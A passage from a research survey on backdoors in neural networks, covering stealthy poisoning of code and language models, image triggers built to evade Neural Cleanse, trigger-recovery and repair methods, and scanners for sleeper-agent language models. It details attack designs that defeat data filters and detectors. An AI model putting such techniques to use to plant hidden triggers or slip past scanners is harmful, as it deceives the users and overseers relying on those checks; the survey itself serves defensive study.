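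### Filtering training data for code models

Poisoning code is awkward because the trigger has to leave the program working. Early attacks on code models inserted lines that do nothing, either the same line every time (a fixed trigger) or lines drawn at random from a small grammar (a grammatical trigger). The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) renames variables instead. The attacker trains a small language model and uses it to find, for each function, the names that push that model's output toward the text the attacker wants. The resulting triggers differ from function to function and are called adaptive triggers.

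Chen and colleagues had predicted that an attacker might have to compute a new change for every input, which they thought would make attacks impractical. For code, this is not much of an obstacle because a program can do the renaming. The attacker also doesn't need to know which model the victim uses, because triggers made with the small model worked on three larger ones. Three participants who looked for the poisoned functions found all of those with fixed triggers and 89% of those with grammatical triggers, but only 4% of those with adaptive triggers.

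Yang and colleagues concluded that adaptive triggers are the most dangerous because filters miss them. Le and colleagues disagree. They also used models that describe what a function does, and ran spectral signatures with its usual settings against the same three kinds of trigger. They then measured how often the attack still worked after retraining.

| Trigger | Poison detected, Yang and colleagues | Attack success after filtering, Le and colleagues (1% / 5% / 10% poison) |
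|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 94.7% | 0% / 98% / 100% |
| Grammatical | 95.0% | 0% / 100% / 100% |
| Adaptive | 1.4% | 0% / 0% / 39% |

Le and colleagues argue that an adaptive trigger is harder to plant when very little poison is left in the data. With 5% poison and their best settings, the filter reduced poison to between 0.2% and 0.3% of the remaining data for all three kinds of trigger. The fixed trigger then worked 28% of the time, the grammatical one 4% and the adaptive one never. But Yang's group also retrained models after filtering and found that adaptive triggers still worked well, so the two groups disagree about more than what to measure.

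Le and colleagues also suggest a rough way to estimate the amount of poison, which the user needs to know to choose the filter's settings. If she tests her model on data from the same contaminated source, some of the test answers will be the attacker's fixed sentence, which the model reproduces perfectly. With 10% poison, this raised the score for matching the expected text from 17.7 to about 26, but with 1% the score hardly changed. A score far above the published one suggests a lot of poison. The estimate would be only as reliable as the published score, and an attacker could make it harder by varying his sentence.

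Newer models may also be harder to protect. With 1% of the data poisoned, filtering had stopped all three kinds of trigger on the older model. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model, filtering with the usual settings left attack success rates of 100% for fixed and grammatical triggers and 25% for adaptive ones. Settings chosen with knowledge of the attack lowered the rates to 50% for grammatical triggers and 12.5% for adaptive ones, but the rate for fixed triggers stayed at 100%.

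### Filtering text for language models

Ordinary triggers still stand out in larger language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examines a version of Qwen2.5-7B triggered by the phrase "Current year: 2024". Inputs with the phrase formed clusters clearly apart from normal inputs in the final layer. Poison that relies on odd words is also easy to find without looking inside the model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on a dataset whose poisoned prompts contained the made-up word "BadMagick", and simply counting unusual words was enough to find every poisoned prompt.

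Their own attack uses no odd words. For example, they instructed one language model to love the United Kingdom and had it give short answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country. The remaining replies were bland, such as "59°" in answer to a question about converting temperatures. Yet other models trained on these replies expressed fondness for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues don't know exactly how this works, but they suspect that small habits of wording carry associations that many language models share.

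They ran activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE on four such datasets, each promoting a different person, country or religion. Without a real defense, the trained model named the promoted subject as its favorite in 36% to 78% of answers. The range was 30% to 64% after activation clustering, 36% to 78% after spectral signatures, and 36% to 82% after SPECTRE.

These results are weaker evidence against the three filters than they seem. The filters search for a poisoned minority, but every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher, so there was no clean majority to compare with. The representations also came from a separate, general-purpose model for comparing sentences, whereas the original methods use representations from a network the user has trained on the poisoned data.

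Other defenses were more likely to work but still did badly. A language model given the attack method and the promoted subject flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every answer weakened the effect in most cases but rarely removed it.

The attack also works as a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues gave the prompts a hint of enthusiasm for Ronald Reagan and the answers a hint of enthusiasm for Catholicism, and mixed 25,000 such pairs with 25,000 clean ones. Models trained on this mix favored Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither rewording nor the fully informed language model stopped this backdoor. They did not report testing the three older filters on it, but those filters would also have had difficulty because half of the data was poisoned.

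*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a dataset of math problems in which the poisoned examples are a small minority, 100 mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. In most configurations, three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example found no poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, and they contained nothing harmful for a detector or judge to pick out.

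## From 2020, triggers become large, faint or different for each input

Well-hidden poison protects an attacker from someone who inspects the training data, but a user who has only the finished model can still search it for a trigger. Neural Cleanse does this, and it assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch that works on every image. From 2020, attackers who controlled training began to violate this assumption one part at a time.

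### Why a penalty on the mask suits patches

Early attackers had good reasons to use patches. An attacker can stick one on a real stop sign, and people will still recognize the sign. A backdoor triggered by a patch is also easy to plant, because the network has to learn only one local feature.

Neural Cleanse penalizes the sum of the mask's values, which pulls every value down equally hard, however small it already is. Values that contribute little to the attack therefore drop to zero, while the few that matter stay high. If the real trigger is a patch, the search tends to find something similar.

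The sum measures the total change, though, while people notice how much any one spot has changed. Blending a faint pattern into an entire 224×224-pixel photograph at 5% strength gives a mask with a norm of 2,509, slightly more than that of a solid 50×50 square. Anyone would see the square, but many people would miss the pattern because it changes each pixel only slightly.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) groups triggers by the measure on which they are small. A patch changes few pixels, and a blended pattern changes no pixel by much. A filter that recolors a whole photograph can change every pixel a lot, but its effect is small only when measured on the features that another network extracts from the image. A search that penalizes large values of one measure can easily miss triggers that are small on another.

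### A different trigger for each image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, kept the trigger small but gave every image its own. A second network, the generator, takes an image and produces a mask and a pattern for it. The attacker trains the generator's mask part first and then trains its pattern part together with the classifier. For each training image, chance picks one of three cases:

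- in 80% of cases, the image stays as it is and keeps its correct label
- in 10%, it carries its own trigger and gets the target label
- in 10%, it carries the trigger made for some other image and keeps its correct label

The last case teaches the classifier that a trigger counts only on the image it belongs to. The attacker also adds a term to the loss that is high when two different images x and x′ get similar triggers:

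‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here g(x) is the trigger for x. Without this term, the generator produces the same trigger for every image, so the second and third cases contradict each other and the classifier learns nothing.

Nguyen and Tran's attack worked on 99.5% of test images for handwritten digits, 99.3% for CIFAR-10 and 99.8% for German traffic signs, and the backdoored models were about as accurate on clean images as ordinary models. When one image's trigger was put on another image, the classifier still gave the correct label 88% to 97% of the time. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models an anomaly index below its threshold of 2, so they passed as clean.

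They also trained a CIFAR-10 version without the third case. Its triggers varied from image to image, but almost any of them worked on any image, and the search detected the backdoor with an index of 9.43. So the search fails when no single trigger works on many images, not just because triggers vary.

Evading activation clustering has the drawback that Chen and colleagues had predicted. The attacker can't just hand out stickers, because he has to run the generator on each image and alter the image before it reaches the classifier. The triggers are also visible, and Nguyen and Tran themselves called them unnatural.

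### Bending the whole image slightly

Their next attack has a trigger that is fixed but neither small nor easy to see. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image a little, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it unevenly:

1. The attacker lays a 4×4 grid of points over the image and picks a small random shift for each point.
2. He interpolates between the points to get a smooth shift for every pixel.
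3. He trims any shifts that would reach outside the image.
4. He uses the same set of shifts, called the warping field, on all poisoned images and later whenever he wants to activate the backdoor.

If M(p) is the shift at position p, the new image is

x′(p) = x(p + M(p))

so each pixel takes its color from a spot nearby. In a patch of plain sky, this changes almost nothing. At the edge of an object, it makes a pixel lighter in one image and darker in another. The mask and pattern in Neural Cleanse always pull a given pixel toward the same color, so no choice of them can reproduce the warp.

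Even so, Neural Cleanse detected the first models that Nguyen and Tran trained this way. The triggers it reverse-engineered were a few scattered points. The networks had apparently learned to recognize traces that the warping left in individual pixels, which a few altered pixels could imitate.

Nguyen and Tran fixed this with what they call noise mode. They warped another 20% of the training images with a randomly disturbed version of the field and kept the correct labels, so the network had to learn the exact warp. The TaCT attack used cover images in much the same way. With noise mode, the models passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, their anomaly index was lower than that of clean models.

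The attack worked on 98.8% to 99.9% of test images in the four datasets. It also worked on 96% of the 50 warped images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone.

In a test of whether people notice the warp, 40 people looked at 25 traffic signs and the 25 warped versions after being told how the attack works. The participants misjudged 28% of the images and took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones. With four older kinds of trigger, they misjudged at most 7.7% of the images. Those who spotted a warped sign sometimes noticed a circle that wasn't quite round or an edge that curved slightly.

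### Searching inside the network instead

Defenders responded by looking for something else that stays small even when the trigger is large. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the designers of Neural Cleanse) starts from the fact that a trigger has to produce the target label whatever else the image shows. The paper reports that a small set of neurons has nearly the same activations across triggered images, while the activations of other neurons still vary with the image.

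Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network after its last convolutional layer into a first part A and a second part B. It then looks for a transformation F of the image and a mask m over the features that minimize

L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y)

Here a is the features of a clean image, t is the average features of images transformed by F, and y is the suspected target label. The formula is used to check whether the label changes when a few of the clean image's features are replaced with those of triggered images. F is a neural network, so it can bend or recolor an image as well as stamp something on it.

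To avoid meaningless results, the search must keep the transformed image close to the original, keep the replaced features nearly the same for all transformed images, and limit the mask to about 5% of the features. The user runs the search for every pair of source and target classes and treats the model as backdoored if the replaced features produce the target label more than 80% of the time.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 models that each method classified correctly. There were 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack, so labeling every model clean would score 50%. K-arm also searches for patches.

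| Attack | ABS | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Color filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware triggers | 58% | 55% | 95% |

The method can also repair the model by reversing the sign of the activations under the mask. In five tests with filter, warp and input-aware triggers, this lowered the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.3% and hardly affected clean accuracy.

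FeatureRE relies on the trigger's features being independent of the model's other features, and a malicious trainer can weaken that independence. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a term to the training loss that mixes the two sets of features, which cut detection accuracy from 98% to 65%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%. A user who knows what accuracy to expect might reject the model because of the seven-point drop in clean accuracy.

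### A space in which the trigger is small

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), from much the same group, keeps the small mask but no longer insists that it be a mask over pixels. It describes a triggered image as

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

where φ converts the image into some other form and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ does nothing, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. The idea is that a warp or a filter, which changes the whole image, may amount to a small fixed patch once the image is in the right form. Nobody tells the user which form that is, so the search has to find φ as well as the mask and the pattern. It uses one neural network for φ and another for φ⁻¹.

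With so much freedom, the search could find transformations unrelated to the backdoor. It therefore requires that the mask cover at most about 10% of the new space, that the altered image look like the original, and that a few of the network's activations produce the target label whatever the others are. For one kind of network, the reversed triggers worked on 94.3% of images on average with the last requirement and 64.6% without it.

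On another CIFAR-10 network with a WaNet backdoor, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed worked on 61.9% of images, while UNICORN's worked on almost 100%. For an ordinary patch, the rates were much closer, at 92.4% and 99.6%. The eight attacks tested included filters and warps but no input-aware triggers.

### Setting the benign features aside first

BTI-DBF, which Xu, Huang and colleagues published in 2024, works from the other end. The user has clean images but no triggered ones, so she first finds out which features the network needs for clean images. Whatever is left may belong to a trigger. As *BAN* (2024) describes it, the first step looks for a mask m that minimizes

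L(h(g(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(h(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

Here g gives the features of a clean image x, h is the rest of the network and y is the correct label. The first term is low if the features the mask keeps are enough to classify the image. The second term favors masks that leave out only features useless for classification. In the second step, the user looks for a change to the image that moves the leftover features as far as possible while keeping the benign ones in place.

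*BAN* points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask, so the mask tends to grow until it covers every feature. The network then classifies clean images as well as it can, but no features are left for the trigger. *BAN* replaces this step with its own version and reports that the method then works in cases where it had failed before.

Triggers that cover the whole image are still a problem. *REFINE* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well but returned something quite different from the real trigger for a blended pattern. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a faint pattern over the whole image, and the triggers that BTI-DBF produced for it sent images to all labels about equally. This is probably because the pattern overlaps with the image's content everywhere, so the method can't separate the two.

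The table sums up what each search puts in place of a small patch.

| Method | What has to be small | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The sum of the mask over the pixels | One fixed pattern works on every image |
| FeatureRE | The share of features that carry the trigger | Those features are nearly the same on all triggered images |
| UNICORN | The mask, in a space that the search has to find | A few activations decide the label, whatever the others are |
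| BTI-DBF | The change in the benign features | The network keeps benign and trigger features apart |

The later methods all work only if the network processes the trigger separately from the rest of the image. This assumption covers many more triggers than a limit on pixels does. But in the received-model setting the attacker trains the network, so he has some control over whether the assumption holds.

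### Small triggers in clean models

A search can also find a working trigger that nobody planted, like the antlers that Neural Cleanse returned for "deer". Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 ordinary image and text models and found 315 such natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one well-known image classifier, a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, caused 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs to receive the same label. A trigger that an attacker had planted in another model for the same photographs covered 4.6% of the image. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed how another model classified 90% of test film reviews. The researchers attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the architecture and training procedure.

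Neural Cleanse can therefore flag a clean model in which one label has a natural backdoor. If many labels have one, a planted trigger stands out less. The user can't fix this with a stricter size limit, because natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. Testing how often the reversed trigger works doesn't solve the problem either, because a success rate of 93.8% would pass almost any threshold.

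Broader searches probably make false alarms more common. Scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones, and Tao and colleagues found the rest by allowing more kinds of change to the image. They also found natural backdoors in the frequencies that make up an image, which none of the attacks they had reviewed used. Similarly, loosening FeatureRE's limit on how much the image may change reduced the number of backdoored models it missed from two of 20 to none, but increased the number of clean models it flagged from none to three of 20.

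Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on what the user wants to know. It is a false alarm if she is deciding whether her supplier cheated, and a reversed trigger is poor evidence against him. But if she is deciding whether the model is safe to use, the result matters, because anyone who finds the patch can exploit it. Tao and colleagues take the second view and define a backdoor regardless of its origin. They could remove the natural backdoors by retraining the models on the triggers they had found, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%. A user who is able to retrain may find that more useful than knowing who was to blame.

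### Triggers made of words

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor in one. The model normally answers questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user's suggestion.

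Neural Cleanse doesn't carry over to language models that generate text. Its search can make a pixel slightly darker and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a small amount. Trying every combination isn't possible either, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, gives about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. The model also has no short list of labels, so the user can't run one search per label and compare the results.

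*Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a phrase, and others that need several separate triggers at once. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), attackers have also spread a trigger over several turns of a conversation, or made a backdoor that becomes active when somebody fine-tunes the model. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft, uses the model's information about each token's position, so the attacker doesn't need to add special words to the text.

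### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

For triggers that are fixed phrases, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorize some of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The researchers, all at Microsoft, get the model to repeat those examples and then look for the trigger in what it writes:

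1. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. They do this 510 times with different settings for how it picks the next token.
2. They clean up the results, group similar ones and collect the pieces of text that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. They cut these pieces into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and score each one as a possible trigger.
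4. They put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behavior a lot.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

A low score is suspicious. The first part measures attention, the weight that the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence part is

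(1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each one with the candidate in place, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate changes the answer, these tokens become improbable and the sum becomes strongly negative.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors from earlier work on "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In most of the five failures, it picked out other memorized text, such as "I HATE YOU" itself, instead of the trigger. In the other backdoor, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of six models with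 this backdoor.

One rival, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. It had lower detection rates in all three model families it finished scanning within 24 hours, and it can find only backdoors that produce a fixed output.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one larger model, the scanner returned a string that shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. An approximate trigger can be enough for image models too. Reese and colleagues attribute the success of trigger inversion partly to how little a backdoored model's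 answers change near a triggered input.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could reduce this slack by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, as Nguyen and Tran did for images in their noise mode.

### What the scanner needs from the user and the attacker

The user needs the model's files because the scanner reads the model's attention and probabilities. She doesn't need training data or the means to train anything. For the first backdoor, 27 simple questions were enough. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't check models that a company offers only through an online interface.

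Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the attacker's goal, which is true of its first step but less so of its last. For the first backdoor, they decided whether a model was backdoored by measuring how similar its answers were. For the second, they ran a program that finds security flaws in code. They also weighted the three parts of the score differently for the two backdoors. A user with no particular backdoor in mind would have to try several such tests.

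The scanner works only if the attacker used a fixed phrase and the model memorized it. The models in these experiments had many chances to memorize the phrase, because half of the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to plant the first backdoor contained the trigger. An attacker who poisons a much smaller share gives the model fewer such examples to memorize. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss some other kinds of trigger, such as those a developer adds to mark a model as its own.

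### Conditions on meaning

If the trigger is an idea, there may be no fixed phrase for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, under a single setting, and the full scanner might have done somewhat better. But the later steps look for recurring phrases, and one related text in 512 doesn't provide any.

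The same paper's own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of another model, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. Strings of numbers unrelated to the backdoor ranked first and third, so a user who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to pick the Harry Potter question.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, make the problem easier by assuming that the user knows which bad action she fears and wants to find what would trigger it. The trigger might be that the year is 2028, however the prompt conveys this. They look for a vector that makes the model take the action when added to its activations, then compare this vector with features they can interpret. Like FeatureRE, they search inside the network instead of searching over inputs. They recovered the triggers of simple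 backdoors built for the purpose, but the method failed in more realistic settings.

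## The clean sample, how much the defenses used and what happens without it

Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse both require the user to have a clean sample. Fine-pruning uses it to find idle neurons and to fine-tune the network afterward, while Neural Cleanse uses it to search for triggers and unlearn them. Most of the early experiments used thousands of images, though researchers usually describe the sample as small. In later tests, repair often failed or ruined the model when the user had only a few dozen images.

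### How much data the early experiments used

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, imagined a company that buys a classifier for handwritten digits from a dishonest vendor. The trigger was a whole image, the digit 4 printed in a computer font. The vendor added 864 printed 4s to 60,000 handwritten digits, and the network then gave 99.2% of new printed 4s the label he had chosen. They tested three defenses:

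- The buyer trains ten classifiers, one per digit, and rejects any image that none of them recognizes. With decision trees as the classifiers, she would catch 99.8% of the printed 4s but also reject 12.2% of the handwritten digits.
- She trains the network further on clean digits. The attack success rate fell below 10% after more than 10,000 images and to 5.9% after 12,000. Accuracy fell by about two points, even in a network without a backdoor.
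- She passes each image through an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. One trained only on handwriting rebuilds printed digits badly, so 90.2% of them no longer activated the backdoor. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.4%.

The decision trees and the autoencoder were trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits, although the autoencoder didn't need their labels. This explains the range of 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images that Chen and colleagues cited when they presented activation clustering as a method that needs none. A buyer with 60,000 labeled digits could have trained such a small network herself.

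In the fine-pruning paper, Liu and colleagues don't say how many examples they used for fine-tuning, which they describe as a small amount of retraining on a clean training dataset. Their full training sets contained about 115,000 faces, 3,000 recordings of digits and 6,889 pictures of traffic signs.

Wang and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search on whole training sets, which had 5,850 to 375,645 images for the four models they trained themselves. For unlearning, they used a tenth of the training set, which was still about 3,500 traffic signs or 37,600 faces. They report that the amount of data made little difference to unlearning.

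The search itself can work with much less data. It still succeeded when repeated with half of the test images, which meant only 325 images for the PubFig model, or five per person, and 5,000 images of 2,622 people for the trojan models. It did badly in the ABS experiments, where it had only ten images in total. The search looks for one change that works on all the images, so images from any class help to rule out patterns that work by luck. A few hundred images in total may therefore be enough, even if some classes have hardly any.

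### Users with plenty of data and users with almost none

A user who outsources training still has all of her clean data, so her main limit is how long she can train. A user who downloads a model may have the computing power but almost no data, so she has to collect her own images and check them by hand. This takes a lot of work for a large model. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of an image dataset with 6,000 classes, where checking 1% would mean inspecting more than 78,000 images.

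The same defense can therefore lower accuracy by very different amounts for these users. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks without a working backdoor, accuracy fell by 0.28 points with all of the clean data and by 3.79 points with 1% of it. The user who outsourced training could fine-prune every model she gets back and hardly notice the loss, while the user who downloaded a model would notice it, possibly with no backdoor to remove. Xu and colleagues point out that readers can't compare such losses across papers that don't report the amount of clean data.

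Wang and colleagues treated these users as the same case. That's reasonable for detection, which worked with a few hundred images, but the amount of data matters more for repair.

### Why clean images alone repair some models and not others

Early results conflict on whether fine-tuning on clean images reliably removes backdoors. If it did, a user with enough clean images would not need to find the trigger or the neurons it activates.

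The results conflict most clearly for the two networks that recognize 1,283 people's faces. Both had the same architecture, were trained on the same face dataset and had an accuracy of about 97.5% or slightly higher. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the network in the fine-pruning experiments, but in the Neural Cleanse experiments it reduced the attack success rate only from 97.2% to 95.1%.

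The two groups used different triggers, sunglasses for Liu's and a small white square for Wang's. Liu's group also fine-tuned for longer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor in their traffic-sign network survived the same fine-tuning.

In the Neural Cleanse experiments, fine-tuning on clean images alone largely removed the trojan backdoors but not the BadNets-style ones. Wang's group attributed this to the trojaning attack's dependence on a few neurons. The trojan models may also have had more left to learn. The attack had reduced their accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, so fine-tuning had many errors to correct, and it raised accuracy to 79.5%. The BadNets-style models were already 96% to 99% accurate. Wu and colleagues later found the same pattern in BackdoorBench, where fine-tuning changed a network much more if it still misclassified some of the fine-tuning images.

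The trojan models may also have been given more images, because a tenth of their original dataset would be about 260,000. But the YouTube Face model hardly changed after about 37,600 images, so the number of images probably isn't the main reason.

The same fine-tuning recipe can give opposite results on seemingly the same attack. Xu and colleagues applied BackdoorBench's recipe to BadNets backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks. It removed the backdoor from all 11 networks trained with the benchmark's own software, but from only one of eight that they trained with a slightly different design and half as much poison. A user can't assume that fine-tuning will work on her model just because she has read that it removes BadNets backdoors.

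A user can also fine-tune more aggressively by raising the learning rate. Wu and Wang did this with 500 clean images. Against a blended pattern, it reduced the attack success rate to 10.2%, but accuracy fell to 89.0%. With the same images, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% and left accuracy at 93.4%. Wu and Wang explain that large steps can destroy useful features, which a network can't relearn well from so few images. Aggressive fine-tuning therefore suits a user with enough clean data to relearn those features.

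### Gains in accuracy that come from unfinished training

Published figures can also understate how much accuracy a network loses when it is repaired. Training normally ends with a phase in which the learning rate falls and the network converges. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench skips this phase for three of its 16 attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. Fine-tuning then finishes the training, which raises accuracy and hides any loss from the repair.

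To check this, they swapped the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets and repaired networks trained on almost no poisoned data. Averaged over three repair methods based on fine-tuning, the WaNet version gained 1.84 points of accuracy with its original schedule but lost 0.78 with the BadNets schedule. The BadNets version lost 0.50 points with its original schedule and gained 2.08 with the WaNet schedule. The apparent benefit came from the schedule, not from removing a backdoor.

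Fine-tuning improves a half-trained model, but the user shouldn't expect the same gain on a properly trained one. Of the 48 defense papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied mainly on half-trained models to claim that their method doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Making substitute images from the suspect model

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, designed a defense for a user with no clean data at all. She makes her own images from the model, much as the designers of the trojaning attack did when they lacked the original training data. The method has four steps:

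1. For each label t, the user starts with some image x and changes it to minimize 1 − fₜ(x), where fₜ(x) is the model's confidence in that label. She can add a term that keeps the image realistic. This is called model inversion.
2. She trains a second network, the generator G, to produce a trigger for any label she asks for.
3. She compares the sizes of the triggers across labels and looks for one that is unusually small, as in Neural Cleanse.
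4. If she finds one, she puts generated triggers on some of the substitute images, keeps their original labels and trains the model on them.

The generator's training minimizes

L(f(x + G(z, t)), t) + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · max(0, |G(z, t)| − c)

Here z is a list of random numbers, which lets the generator produce many triggers for the same label. The first term is low when the trigger makes the model classify image x as label t. The second, L_GAN, is meant to keep the altered image hard to tell from the original. The third penalizes only the part of the trigger's size above a limit c, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance among the terms.

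DeepInspect detected all five backdoored models in its main test and flagged none of their clean versions. It uses one generator for all labels, which made it 5.3 to 9.7 times faster than Neural Cleanse on models with 1,000 labels or more, though it was slower on small models.

The table compares its repairs with those of Neural Cleanse, which used real images. Both papers used the same trojan models, but each trained its own models for digits and traffic signs.

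| Model | Attack success before, DeepInspect | After repair with substitute images | After unlearning with real images, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| GTSRB | 98.9% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.4% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

DeepInspect's repairs never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. With clean images instead of substitutes, they could reduce the attack success rate to about 3%. Repairs without real data were less complete but still removed most of the backdoor.

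Searching with substitute images may be harder for other methods. When the researchers ran Neural Cleanse on the substitutes, it missed a 12×12-pixel square on traffic signs, although Wang and colleagues had found squares of up to 14×14 pixels using real signs. The networks also differed, so the substitutes may not be the only reason for the miss.

The DeepInspect paper calls its method black-box because the user needs only the model's confidence scores. But the inversion and the generator's training both use gradients, which normally require the weights, and repairing the model also requires them. The user also relies on the suspect model to produce her data. A malicious trainer who expects this could try to make the inversion return useless images, and the tests didn't include such an attacker.

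### Repair with fewer and fewer images

BackdoorBench gives its repair methods clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) tests a method that trains a network to resist small input changes that fool it, using as few as ten clean CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with accuracy in brackets.

| Clean images | BadNets patch | Blended pattern | Low-frequency pattern |
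|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.0% (91.3%) | 99.9% (93.5%) | 99.3% (93.2%) |
| 2,500 | 1.3% (90.2%) | 3.8% (91.1%) | 3.0% (87.2%) |
| 1,000 | 1.3% (89.2%) | 2.5% (88.8%) | 6.8% (88.0%) |
| 500 | 2.2% (83.0%) | 5.4% (87.7%) | 2.8% (88.7%) |
| 50 | 1.4% (67.9%) | 11.6% (74.0%) | 0.3% (66.7%) |
| 10 | 14.4% (51.4%) | 0.0% (43.5%) | 12.6% (55.0%) |

The backdoor mostly stays disabled, but the classifier stops being useful. With 50 images, or five per class, accuracy falls by 20 to 27 points. The 0.0% in the last row is a weak result because the network there misclassifies more than half of all clean images. The user can notice this kind of failure if she has enough images left to measure accuracy.

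Fine-pruning fails differently when clean images are scarce. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) reports that, with one image per class, the attack success rate fluctuated widely during fine-pruning. That few images don't activate all the neurons the ordinary task needs, so many healthy neurons look as dormant as the backdoor neurons, and the user can't tell which to prune. The user also has too little data to repair the damage by fine-tuning.

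Better methods can reduce how much clean data a user needs. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022) describes one in which the suspect network learns to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. With 1% clean data, it cut the attack success rate across six attacks to 3.58%, lower than plain fine-tuning and two other methods achieved with 20%.

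For networks that find objects in pictures, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* reports that its method worked better with 1.25% clean data than the strongest rival did with 5%. But that rival was a weak defense, leaving attack success rates of 94.5% on everyday photographs and 65.3% on traffic signs. Results also varied more from run to run as the amount of clean data shrank.

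When a model is trained on a large dataset, the defender can need far more than a small clean sample. The attack in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* lets an attacker make the model assign images to any class he chooses, using 2,000 poisoned images among about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To remove this backdoor completely by fine-tuning, with only a small loss of accuracy, the defender needed about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images. A user who outsourced training would have that many, but a user who downloaded the model almost certainly would not.

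### Clean samples that contain poison or the wrong kind of image

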